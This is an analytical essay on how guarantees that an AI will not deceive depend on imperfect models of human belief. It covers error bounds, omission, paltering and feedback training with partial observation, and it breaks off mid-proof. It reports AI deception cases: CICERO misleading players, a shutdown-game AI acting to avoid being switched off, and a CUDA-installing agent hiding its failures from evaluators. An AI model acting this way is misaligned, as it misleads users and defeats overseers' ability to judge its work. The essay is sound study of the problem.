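# How guarantees of non-deception fail when an AI is optimized against an imperfect model of human belief

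## What a guarantee of non-deception promises and which model it rests on

To deceive someone is to cause them to believe something false. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can do this at scale because they talk with many millions of people. Developers train them to achieve goals, such as a sale or a good rating, and a false belief in the listener sometimes helps achieve those goals. A guarantee of non-deception is a claim that no output a particular system may produce will leave its readers further from the truth than they were before, or at least not by more than a small stated amount.

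Checking a guarantee of non-deception requires knowing what readers come to believe, and researchers can't interview every reader about every output. They therefore use a human-belief model, which is a formal or learned predictor of what a person will believe after seeing an AI's output. The guarantee holds only as far as this predictor is accurate. Developers optimize AI systems, by training or by search, and an optimized system may come to favour the outputs on which the predictor is wrong. The predictor's errors might be tolerable if the AI instead produced a random sample of ordinary text.

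### Deception as an effect on the listener

Definitions of deception differ over whether the deceiver must intend to deceive. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Peter Park and colleagues, defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition requires only a regular pattern of behaviour, not that the AI literally have beliefs or goals. One example in the survey is CICERO, which Meta built to play the alliance game Diplomacy. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England there, which misled England's player regardless of what happened inside the program.

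*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) takes the opposite approach and counts as deception only deliberate attempts to create or maintain a belief that the language model considers false. To apply that definition, an examiner has to establish what the AI takes to be true and what it is trying to do. A guarantee based on this definition would be a claim about the AI's inner workings. The guarantee discussed below is a claim about listeners' beliefs. It is stricter than Park and colleagues' definition in one respect, because it counts any induced false belief, even if the falsehood serves no further end.

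A guarantee of non-deception needs a model of the listener because deception depends on how the audience interprets a message. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false, so one can identify a lie without knowing anything about the audience. A seller who exaggerates a product's quality to a buyer who expects this and discounts it correctly has lied without deceiving anyone. A seller who mentions only the favorable facts may deceive without lying. A fact-checker that reads only the output will misjudge both cases if it is used to detect deception.

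A definition of deception that refers only to behaviour, and not to beliefs, still requires a model of the human. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives a behavioural definition of an incentive to deceive with respect to one chosen variable. In the paper's shutdown game, an AI is either aligned with a human's preferences or not, with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. It gains 10 points if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if not, while its choice to help or not is worth a single point either way. In the equilibrium the paper studies, the AI always helps and the human never shuts it down. If the human could observe the AI's type directly, the human would shut it down half the time. The definition counts this difference in behaviour as an incentive to deceive, provided that the AI's influence works only through the hidden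 type. Applying the test therefore requires knowing how the human would act if they could observe the type, which never happens in the game. To predict this, the paper assumes that the human responds optimally, which is itself a demanding model of the listener.

### The guarantee in symbols

Take a list of propositions numbered $i = 1, \dots, k$. Write $s_i$ for the truth of proposition $i$, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Write $b_i^0$ for a person's degree of belief in it before the AI speaks, and $b_i(a)$ for the degree of belief after output $a$, both between 0 and 1. Misbelief is the distance from the truth:

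$$m_i(a) = |b_i(a) - s_i|, \qquad m_i^0 = |b_i^0 - s_i|.$$

Nobody observes $b_i(a)$ in advance. The human-belief model supplies a prediction, $\hat b_i(a)$, and from it a predicted misbelief $\hat m_i(a) = |\hat b_i(a) - s_i|$, with $\hat m_i^0$ for the predicted starting point. The guarantee is then

$$\hat m_i(a) - \hat m_i^0 \le \tau \quad \text{for every permitted output } a \text{ and every proposition } i,$$

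where $\tau$ is the tolerance, the largest rise in predicted misbelief that the rule permits. This is a belief-relative guarantee. Every belief in it wears a hat, so it is a statement about the model's predictions, and it becomes a statement about people only if the predictions are good. The truth values $s_i$ have no hat because the rule takes them as known. In practice someone has to supply those as well, and an AI that advises on open questions in medicine will often face propositions whose truth nobody can fill in.

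The rule applies to each proposition separately. If it limited only the total over all propositions, an output could move a reader 0.4 further from the truth on a major point and still pass by moving the reader 0.1 closer on each of four minor ones.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as the output $a$. If $a$ is a single message and $\tau$ is 0.05, ten messages can each stay within the tolerance and together shift a belief by half the scale. A guarantee meant for conversations has to treat the whole conversation as the output.

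The third choice is the baseline. The formula compares the person's beliefs with what they believed beforehand, so an AI that withholds a fact and leaves the person as ignorant as before breaks no rule. Sobel instead compares them with the beliefs that the best available alternative would have produced. In his definition, a message is deceptive if the beliefs it produces are a blend of the beliefs that some other available message would have produced and beliefs that give the true state no chance at all. For a yes-or-no question, this means that a message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another that left the person assigning a higher probability to the truth, so silence can be deceptive. This standard is more demanding, and it requires the model to predict the effects of messages that the AI never sent.

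### What the model has to supply

To compute $\hat b_i(a)$, a model needs a list of propositions, a starting belief for each, and a rule that turns an output into new beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a listener with these parts. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come to a house showing. The state of the world is a vector of facts about the house, each true or false. The seller's utterance asserts, denies or omits each fact. The listener starts from a prior belief and updates it by Bayes's rule, naively assuming that whatever the seller states is true with probability $1 - \epsilon$.

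Suppose the house has no garage, the buyer thinks a garage is as likely as not, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If the seller claims there is a garage, the buyer's belief in it goes from 0.5 to 0.9, so predicted misbelief rises by 0.4. If the seller admits there is none, predicted misbelief falls to 0.1. Now suppose the buyer has seen a photograph of the street and starts at 0.05. The same false claim raises this buyer's belief to about 0.32, an increase of 0.27. A tolerance of 0.3 would permit the lie to the second buyer but not to the first, so whether a lie is permitted depends on the prior as much as on the update rule. If the seller doesn't mention the garage, the naive listener has nothing to update on and stays at the prior, whereas real buyers sometimes wonder why a seller has skipped a question.

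In addition to this formula, Abdulhai and colleagues used a separate language model in their experiments, which read the dialogue so far and reported the listener's beliefs. This is now an obvious way to build a belief model, since language models can take in free text and a hand-written update rule cannot. But it makes the update rule very hard to inspect, because the rule is spread across the model's weights instead of written as a formula with a parameter $\epsilon$ that one can dispute.

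The list of propositions also raises a problem of size. The most complete account of a person's beliefs would assign a probability to every possible state of the world. Twenty yes-or-no facts already give more than a million states, and an AI agent acting over many steps passes through sequences of them. Earlier theoretical work modeled the human this way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it unrealistic that people carry such distributions in their heads, and prohibitive to write one down. They propose that people think in features, which are higher-level properties of what the AI did, each present to some extent. A belief is then a list of feature strengths, so the 20 facts need only 20 numbers.

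Their human-belief model has four components. The first is a set of features. The second is an ontology, a function $\lambda$ that gives the true strength of each feature in what the AI did. The third is a feature belief function $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the error rate above) that gives the strength a person believes each feature has after observing what the AI did. The fourth restricts which values a person might attach to the features. In the notation of the guarantee, $\lambda$ corresponds to the truth $s$ and $\epsilon$ to the belief $b$. In one of their examples, a person judges code written by an AI, with features for vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block of code is valid and contains a vulnerability, so its true strengths are (1, 0, 0, 1). The person misses the vulnerability and believes the strengths are (0, 0, 0, 1).

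Lang and Forré instead want the model so they can work out what people value from the feedback they give. They suggest that a reward given under a false impression should count towards what the person believed had happened. In the code example, if the person never sees a block in which they do recognize a vulnerability, their feedback fits a value system that rewards vulnerabilities just as well as one that penalizes them. Adding one block in which they spot the flaw removes the ambiguity, even though they still misread the other block. So a correct model of someone's mistakes can be enough to correct for them. But Lang and Forré concede that nobody has an explicit specification of a person's feature set, and they go on to look for a weaker condition under which an inexact model would do.

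Twenty separate numerical features also do not record how a reader's beliefs relate to one another. A reader may be right about whether each of two drugs is safe but badly wrong about whether they are safe together. The guarantee covers the combination only if the list includes it as a separate proposition.

### Which beliefs count

If the list contained everything, almost no output would pass. A reader who receives a message also learns that the AI chose to send it, and draws conclusions about what the AI knows, what it thought worth mentioning and what it left out. Some of those conclusions will be wrong, even when the message is honest and helpful. Readers also draw wrong conclusions when the AI says nothing.

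A true report can increase misbelief even in a perfect reasoner who receives perfect evidence. Suppose a patient with a fever assigns a probability of 0.4 to influenza, 0.3 to Covid and 0.3 to a bacterial infection, and actually has influenza. An AI truthfully reports that a reliable test has excluded the bacterial infection. The patient correctly updates to 0.57 for influenza and 0.43 for Covid. The patient is now better informed, but misbelief about the proposition "I have Covid" has risen by 0.13, so a guarantee with a tolerance of 0.1 forbids the report. The philosopher Brian Skyrms's criterion also counts the report as misleading, because it raises the probability of Covid. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* summarizes the criterion as saying that a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one.

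Part of this objection has a technical answer. If the three diagnoses are competing answers to a single question, one can judge the whole probability distribution over them at once. Sobel's definition does this, and it does not count the report as deceptive when the alternative is silence, because the report raises the probability of the true answer. But this works for only one question at a time, so it doesn't help a reader who takes a correct answer about influenza as a sign that the AI is equally reliable on drug interactions. Another reply is to forbid only the misleading that an AI intends, but then the examiner must again find out what the AI intends.

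In practice, somebody shortens the list. The seller task of Abdulhai and colleagues measures the buyer's beliefs about five features of a house, but not the buyer's opinion of the neighbourhood or the seller. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it means that a guarantee depends on a judgement, made before any mathematics, about which beliefs matter to people, and the finished formula does not show that judgement. CICERO illustrates what a narrow list can leave out. Meta trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. That training did not prevent broken promises, and even if it had worked perfectly, it would not have covered false statements about anything other than moves. *AI Deception* records that after a ten-minute outage, a player asked CICERO where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend, which is misleading about who was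 playing.

I would not treat this as a reason to give up on belief-relative guarantees.

A promise that covers dosage, price and side effects is useful to a patient as long as the patient can see what it covers.

### A proof inside its model

Cryptographers have long experience with guarantees of this form. A security proof specifies what an attacker can see, what they can request and how much computing they can do, then shows that no such attacker can break the system, given some assumption about a hard mathematical problem. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can recover a secret key by timing a device that uses it. In a simple implementation of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, the device performs an extra multiplication for every key bit that is 1, so the running time depends on the key. Three years later Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun recovered keys from measurements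 of power consumption. Engineers call these sources of information side channels. The attacks did not refute the security proofs, which covered attackers who see inputs and outputs but not attackers who can also measure time or power. A belief-relative guarantee has the same structure, with a specified listener in place of the specified attacker. It is somewhat weaker than this comparison suggests, because cryptographers who knew about timing could add it to their model and write code whose running time does not depend on the key, whereas nobody has a comparably detailed description of how a reader works.

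### Penalty, filter and audit

Developers can put one and the same belief model to work at different points, and the resulting assurances differ. As a training penalty, the model's prediction enters the score that training maximizes, for instance as

$$r(a) - w \cdot \max_i \left(\hat m_i(a) - \hat m_i^0\right),$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for doing the task and $w$ sets the weight of the penalty. This discourages predicted misbelief without bounding it. With $w = 1$, a lie that raises predicted misbelief by 0.4 and earns 0.5 in additional task reward still pays.

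After the AI drafts an output, a filter computes the predicted rise for every proposition and blocks the draft if any rise exceeds $\tau$. If the filter checks every output, none that breaks the inequality reaches a reader, so the guarantee as written holds by construction, though it covers only the predicted rises.

An auditor samples outputs, runs the belief model on them and reports how many breach the tolerance. If 3,000 randomly drawn outputs contain no breach, the auditor can say with about 95 per cent confidence that the overall rate of breaches, as computed by the model, is below one in a thousand.

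A developer can use one belief model in several of these roles. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same measure of listeners' beliefs to compare eight existing language models and to compute the reward for training a less deceptive one. Reusing a belief model is understandable, since a good one is expensive to build. But if an audit applies the filter's model to outputs that have already passed the filter, it will find no breaches, however misled the readers are. To find deception that the filter missed, the auditor needs belief estimates from a separately built model or from the readers themselves.

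## How an error in the belief model becomes a false belief the guarantee misses

A filter that enforces the tolerance controls only the predicted rise in misbelief. The true rise differs from the predicted one by whatever the belief model gets wrong. The model has two chances to be wrong, because it has to estimate what a person believed before reading an output as well as what they believe afterwards. Each model error is the distance between a real belief and a predicted one:

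$$e_i(a) = |b_i(a) - \hat b_i(a)|, \qquad e_i^0 = |b_i^0 - \hat b_i^0|.$$

### The error bound

Adding and subtracting the predicted values splits the true rise into three parts:

$$m_i(a) - m_i^0 = \big(\hat m_i(a) - \hat m_i^0\big) + \big(m_i(a) - \hat m_i(a)\big) + \big(\hat m_i^0 - m_i^0\big).$$

The guarantee keeps the first part at or below $\tau$. The truth $s_i$ is either 0 or 1, so misbelief equals either $b_i$ or $1 - b_i$, and an error in a predicted belief becomes an error of the same size in the predicted misbelief. The other two parts therefore add at most $e_i(a)$ and $e_i^0$:

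$$m_i(a) - m_i^0 \le \tau + e_i(a) + e_i^0.$$

The true rise in misbelief is at most the sum of the tolerance, the belief model's error on that output, and its error on the person's prior belief.

This bound is a worst case, and the two errors sometimes cancel. Suppose the seller falsely claims that the house has a garage, and the model wrongly assumes that the buyer has seen the photograph of the street. The model predicts that the buyer's belief in the garage will rise by 0.27, from 0.05 to 0.32, which is within a tolerance of 0.3. The real buyer's belief rises by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. The model's errors are 0.45 on the prior and 0.58 on the output. Adding them to the tolerance gives a bound of 1.33, which is useless because misbelief can't rise by more than 1. Most of the two errors cancels, but because of the remaining 0.13, the lie passes the check even though the real rise exceeds the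 tolerance.

The bound protects people only if someone can limit the errors on every output the system can produce. If no output has a model error above 0.05 and no prior is off by more than 0.05, then a tolerance of 0.1 guarantees that no reader's misbelief rises by more than 0.2. A low average error is not enough, because an average of 0.01 over a thousand test outputs could come from 990 outputs with perfect predictions and ten with predictions that are wrong by the full length of the scale. An optimized AI may produce those ten outputs far more often than they appeared in the test.

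An average error can also look low because errors in opposite directions cancel. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their stance on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. Six language models then predicted each person's final stance from their initial stance, demographics and personality. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest mean difference between predicted and actual stances, 0.011 on a five-point scale. But its mean absolute error, in which opposite errors don't cancel, was 0.82, the second largest of the six. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 0.2, twice a tolerance of 0.1, and even the best model had an error of 0.16. These figures don't transfer directly to a guarantee, since a stance on basic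 income is not a belief about a fact and people's own ratings are noisy, but they show that a model can have a mean difference near zero and still predict individual stances poorly.

In the same experiment, the models did this well only because the researchers gave them each person's real initial stance, which is the prior here. When the models had to generate the initial stances themselves, all six failed to predict where people ended up, and knowing people's demographics and personality did not consistently help. In a conversation, the belief a person holds after one message is their prior for the next, so errors can build up from turn to turn. Pohl and colleagues warn of this "simulation drift" in simulations that run for many rounds. For one or two important propositions, the obvious remedy is to ask the user what they believe before the AI answers.

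### A true statement about bathrooms

A belief model can have the prior exactly right and still miss a false belief. In an appendix, Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer, who needs many bedrooms, assumes that a house with many bathrooms also has many bedrooms, and goes to see the house, which lacks them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 in "many bathrooms" and 0.3 in "many bedrooms". The model has both values correct and treats the two features as independent.

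| Proposition | Truth | Belief before | Predicted belief after | Real belief after | Real change in misbelief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many bathrooms | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Many bedrooms | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |

The filter passes the message because the predicted rise in misbelief about bedrooms is 0, which is within the tolerance of 0.1. The real rise is 0.4. The bound still holds, since 0.4 is less than 0.1 + 0.4 + 0, but the filter has no access to the middle term. An output like this, which misleads real people while the model predicts no false belief, is called a blind spot.

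Treating features as independent also causes errors in the other direction. In a companion example, a small house has many bedrooms and the seller lies that it is big. The buyer concludes that it probably has many bedrooms, which is true and matters most to them. A model that assumes independence counts the false belief about size but misses the improved belief about bedrooms. Abdulhai and colleagues left such correlations out of their experiments because including them would have made it hard for human annotators to judge deception reliably. That is a fair reason for an experiment, but a deployed filter has to deal with buyers who infer one feature from another.

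Adding the correlation to the model would only partly fix the example. A coherent buyer with these priors who learns only that the house has many bathrooms can't raise their belief in many bedrooms above 0.6. The prior is 0.3 for many bedrooms and 0.5 for many bathrooms, so even if every house with many bedrooms also has many bathrooms, the updated belief is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. To reach 0.7, the buyer must either read something into the seller's decision to mention bathrooms or overreact.

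People overreact to surprises, and language models used as stand-ins for them can underestimate by how much. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared human forecasters with several older language models by measuring how strongly each reacted to the latest surprise. In a stable environment, the rational score is 0. People scored 0.59 and GPT-4 scored 0.16, so a belief model built on GPT-4 would have predicted a little over a quarter of the human reaction.

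### What averaging over propositions hides

Even if the buyer reports every belief truthfully, so that the auditor doesn't need a model, the auditor can miss a false belief by averaging. Before the seller's message, the buyer's misbelief is 0.5 about bathrooms and 0.3 about bedrooms, an average of 0.40. Afterwards it is 0 about bathrooms and 0.7 about bedrooms, an average of 0.35. By this measure the buyer is better informed, although the buyer now expects bedrooms that don't exist.

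The belief-relative guarantee avoids this by applying the tolerance to each proposition separately. The measure that Abdulhai and colleagues use adds up the changes over all features and divides by the number of the speaker's utterances, so a gain on one feature offsets a loss on another. Weighting the features by importance helps if someone knows the weights. In the bathroom example, the weighted average registers harm only if bedrooms carry more than five ninths of the total weight, which they would for a family of six but perhaps not for a couple. An average does permit a message that does a lot of good and a little harm, such as the report that rules out a bacterial infection and slightly strengthens a false belief in Covid. But it also lets a speaker offset a serious deception with true statements about minor matters.

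### Missing propositions

The error bound covers only the propositions on the list. Any other proposition has no $\hat b_i$ and therefore no tolerance, so the person's misbelief about it can rise by any amount. In the house-showing task of Abdulhai and colleagues, the list contains the size of the house, the garage, the quietness of the neighbourhood, the basement and the backyard. It omits bathrooms and bedrooms, so the measure would not have covered the seller's remark. A seller who says "I'd need an answer by Friday" might also convince the buyer that other people are bidding, without changing the buyer's beliefs about any of the five listed features.

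More data of the same kind does not reduce this error. If researchers ask a thousand buyers about the same five features, they still won't learn what those buyers believe about rival bidders. Open-ended questions, such as asking buyers to describe the house in their own words, are more likely to reveal a belief that nobody thought to list.

### Implication and omission

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners assume a speaker's remarks are relevant and informative enough for the purpose at hand, and fill in whatever would make them so. A speaker can exploit this to mislead them without saying anything false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, calls this pragmatic distortion and distinguishes it from fabrication and omission.

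Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, measured how well paltering, or misleading people with true statements, works. They gave 80 students the role of a landowner selling a property, with a cash bonus that grew with the price. The land was worth over \$60 million to a commercial developer but at most \$44 million for ordinary residential use. An actor played a buyer who planned a commercial development. When the seller asked about the plan, the buyer either admitted it, lied, or replied, "We have only ever developed residential property before", which was true.

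Afterwards, 92 per cent of the sellers who heard the admission believed that the buyer planned commercial use, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the misleading true statement and 3 per cent of those who heard the lie. The lowest price sellers would accept averaged \$53.6 million after the admission, \$46.5 million after the true statement and \$45.2 million after the lie, with no significant difference between the last two. A belief model that takes words literally would predict that the true statement changes what sellers believe about the buyer's history but not what they believe about the buyer's plans.

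The experiment doesn't establish how much false belief the sentence added. Some sellers may have held the false belief already, because they knew from the start that the buyer ran a residential firm. No group met a buyer who stayed silent, for comparison. The data are also in question because one of the authors, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations, which she denies, of falsifying data in other papers. On the Many Co-Authors page *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors say that she took no part in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth does not know.

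Vague answers can mislead in a similar way. In a sample dialogue from Abdulhai and colleagues, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the support agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The laptop has no touchscreen, but the customer ends up believing it does. A language model that judged each utterance separately for deception found none.

Deception by omission is harder to score, and another dialogue from Abdulhai and colleagues shows why. A charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen but never mentions that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children and doesn't have a full team of staff. The belief measure gives the conversation a score of 0.25, which they interpret as successful detection of deception by omission. But according to the beliefs they list, the donor was wrong about both omitted facts before the conversation and equally wrong at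 the end, so neither contributes to the score. The whole score comes from a language model's final estimate of the donor's beliefs. In that estimate, the donor no longer believes in the kitchen and now thinks the charity has high overheads, just after the worker has promised transparency and as the donor gives \$1.50. A real donor would have little apparent reason to draw either conclusion. The score is sensible for this conversation, but apparently for the wrong reasons. If the estimator had been more accurate, a guarantee that relied on this measure would have missed the omission.

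### Misjudged trust

A belief model must estimate how much readers trust what the AI tells them. If it assumes that they treat a claim as 60 per cent reliable, it predicts that a false claim will move a reader's belief from 0.5 to 0.6, which a tolerance of 0.1 permits. But a reader who treats the claim as 90 per cent reliable moves to 0.9. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate deception when a listener over-updates on minor cues and understate it when a listener is sceptical, but they reply that their experiments involve a rational listener. The listeners in those experiments are language models, so this provides little evidence about people.

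In the property experiment, sellers did not trust misleading buyers less than honest ones, so the results don't support a belief model that assumes distrust will give people some protection. Before learning the truth, sellers rated their trust in the buyer at 4.7 out of 7 if the buyer had been honest, 5.1 if the buyer had misled them with a true statement and 4.8 if the buyer had lied. The differences were not significant.

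Language models that simulate users also misjudge how people respond to an assistant. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared how often users object when an assistant challenges a position they have stated and when it endorses that position. A simulator can match the overall rate of objections and still fail to change that rate when the assistant's behaviour changes. The study's main GPT-based simulator varied its rate of objections far less than real users did, and tended to repeat its request instead of objecting. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users.

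Simulated customers can also be too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that they volunteer all the relevant information at the start and stay patient when an AI agent makes mistakes. Agents completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones. Such a model may predict that a misunderstanding gets cleared up when a real customer would have left with it.

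### Limited attention and memory

A language model used as a belief model processes the whole answer, whereas people skim. Suppose an AI writes two pages about a medicine and puts the warning about alcohol near the end. The belief model predicts that readers will assign a probability of 0.1 to the false claim that the medicine is safe with alcohol. A reader who stops after the first page assigns it 0.8. The answer is entirely true and includes the warning, but the model's prediction is off by 0.7 for this reader.

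People who have read a correction don't always use it. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still blamed the flammable materials for the fire. A Bayesian listener would have dropped that explanation. If the belief model assumes such a listener, an AI can state a falsehood, retract it, and leave people with a false belief that the model predicts is gone.

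A belief model can also overestimate what readers know. An exploratory analysis in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* found that the main GPT simulator's objections depended much more on whether the assistant was wrong than on whether it disagreed with the user. The simulator even corrected the position it was supposed to be defending. Used as a belief model, it would tend to predict that readers notice errors that only a well-informed reader could catch. A prompt that limited what the simulated user knew made the simulator respond to disagreement more like real users do, but did not stop it from fact-checking.

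Sometimes people can't see enough to judge correctly. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some believed it had succeeded when the hand was only between the camera and the ball. To predict that mistake, a belief model with access to the hand's true position would have to represent the camera angle.

### Differences between people

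Suppose a message shifts the belief of one reader in ten by 0.8 towards a falsehood and doesn't affect the other nine. A model that predicts a shift of 0.08 for everyone gets the average right, and the message passes a tolerance of 0.1. Anyone stating the guarantee has to specify whether $b_i(a)$ is the belief of an average reader or of each reader, because only the second protects the reader who was badly misled.

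The errors that Pohl and colleagues found resemble this case. Their participants often kept their initial stance but tended to move further when they changed it, whereas all six models predicted smaller, more frequent changes. Most of the models also predicted too many neutral stances and too few extreme ones. Participants disagreed about which comments were convincing, and some ranked a comment first that others ranked last. The models' rankings were much more uniform. Newer or more capable models did not always do better, although within a model family the larger ones had smaller errors.

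### Beliefs that change as people adapt

All the errors so far can occur with a reader whose habits never change, but real readers learn from their experience with an AI. Someone who has received fifty correct answers about cooking may start to trust the same AI about medicine, and a belief model fitted to new users will underestimate the effect of the AI's next mistake on that person. Experience can also reduce trust. In the property experiment, sellers who learned that a true statement had misled them lowered their trust in the buyer by about 1.9 points out of 7, nearly as much as those who learned of a lie. A model fitted before that discovery would overestimate how much they would believe the buyer's next statement, even if it were true.

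Predicting this requires a model of how people learn, and matching their average behaviour is weak evidence of having one. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) studied tasks in which people learn about options by choosing repeatedly and seeing the outcomes. The language models' overall choices resembled people's, but they arose from a strong bias towards recent outcomes and did not change in the same way as people's after particular events.

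The guarantee can change the reader trust it depends on. Suppose a developer measures trust at 60 per cent, sets the tolerance so that a false claim raises misbelief by no more than 0.1, and then advertises the AI as certified against deception. If the certificate raises trust to 90 per cent, the same false claim raises misbelief by 0.4, and the filter keeps permitting it until someone measures trust again.

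## A formal case: training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Developers can rely on a wrong belief model without writing one down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a program uses their choices to infer a score for how much they value each output. The developer then trains the AI to produce outputs with high scores.

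The inference normally assumes that people know what the AI did, which amounts to a belief model with no errors. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people see only part of what the AI did, for instance because an AI agent works in the background and the user reads a log. The paper gives the most developed mathematical treatment of how a wrong belief model can make training favour deception.

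### The belief matrix

Let $x$ be everything that happened in one run of a task, and let the return $G(x)$ be the value of that run to the person evaluating it. The evaluator sees only an observation $o$ of the run, such as a log. Let $B(x \mid o)$ be the probability that the evaluator assigns to run $x$ after seeing $o$. These probabilities form the belief matrix $B$, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible run.

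If each run always produces the same observation $O(x)$, the return as it looks to the evaluator is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(x) = \sum_{x'} B(x' \mid O(x))\, G(x').$$

The evaluator averages the returns of all the runs that could have produced the log. When comparing two logs, the evaluator tends to choose the one with the higher average, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose this way, but call the assumption optimistic because they expect real choices to cause problems at least as bad.

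With unlimited comparisons, RLHF that assumes full visibility learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, and treats it as $G$. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true return of a policy $\pi$, which is a rule for how the agent acts, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for its average apparent return. The developer wants a high $J$, but training maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. Two errors measure the gap for a single run:

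$$E^+(x) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(x) - G(x)), \qquad E^-(x) = \max(0,\; G(x) - G_{\text{obs}}(x)).$$

The first is the overestimation error and the second is the underestimation error. A bar, as in $\bar E^+(\pi)$, denotes the average over the runs a policy produces.

Unlike the belief-relative guarantee, this framework tracks only the evaluator's belief about how well the task went. A false belief counts only if it changes the evaluator's estimate of the return.

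### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 to the user and CUDA another 10, but the user loses 5 if an attempt to install CUDA fails. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If it hides a failure this way, the user loses a further $r$.

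After a hidden failure, the log contains only the driver's success message, just as it would if the agent had installed the driver and stopped. Let $p_H$ be the probability that an evaluator who sees this log assigns to a hidden failure. With $r = 1$ and $p_H = 0.5$, the returns are as follows.

| What happened | Log | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Both successes | 11 | 11 |
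| CUDA failed, error logged | Driver success, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver success only | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the driver | Driver success only | 1 | −2 |

Suppose that half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed. An agent that logs its errors earns 3.5 on average and appears to earn 3.5. An agent that hides them earns 3 but appears to earn 4.5, so training selects hiding. In general, hiding looks better than logging whenever

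$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is five sixths, or about 83 per cent. An evaluator who is 80 per cent sure that the log conceals a failure still gives feedback that favours hiding, because the 20 per cent chance that the agent merely stopped makes the log look slightly better than an open failure. If users mind hidden failures much more, say $r = 20$, any suspicion above 20 per cent removes the incentive to hide failures.

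Suspicion can also lead training to select a worse policy. Suppose CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of installing, so that the agent should stop after the driver and earn 1. To an evaluator with $p_H = 0.9$, stopping appears to earn −4.4. Attempting the installation openly earns −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly, so training selects the attempt. Less suspicion wouldn't help, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while hiding errors produces either that log or a visible success. Hiding therefore looks better than stopping at every level of suspicion. If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no value of $p_H$ leads RLHF to the best policy.

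The evaluator's suspicion stays fixed throughout this example. Lang and colleagues prove that if evaluators knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. An evaluator who knew that this agent always attempts CUDA and hides every failure would be certain that the ambiguous log meant a failure, and would correctly judge that hiding earns 3. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it is especially unrealistic during training, when the policy keeps changing.

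### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name two ways in which training can go wrong. Both compare the policy $\pi$ that results from training with the truly best policy $\pi^*$:

- **Deceptive inflation:** $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi^*)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$. The evaluator overestimates the agent more, and the agent looks better as a result of its policy.
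- **Overjustification:** $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi^*)$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$. The evaluator underestimates the agent less, but the user gets a worse result.

In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the co-authors, illustrates both with cleaning the house as a child. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents can see he is cleaning is overjustification, because it takes longer and they are trying to watch television. Emmons adds that the definitions deliberately exclude the agent's internal reasoning. An agent that learns to hide errors by trial and error, without any model of the evaluator, still counts as deceptive.

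Theorem 4.5 connects the definitions to training, assuming that each state of the environment always produces the same observation. Let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, and let $\pi^*$ be one that maximizes $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof is short. For every run, $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging this over each policy's runs and subtracting one result from the other gives

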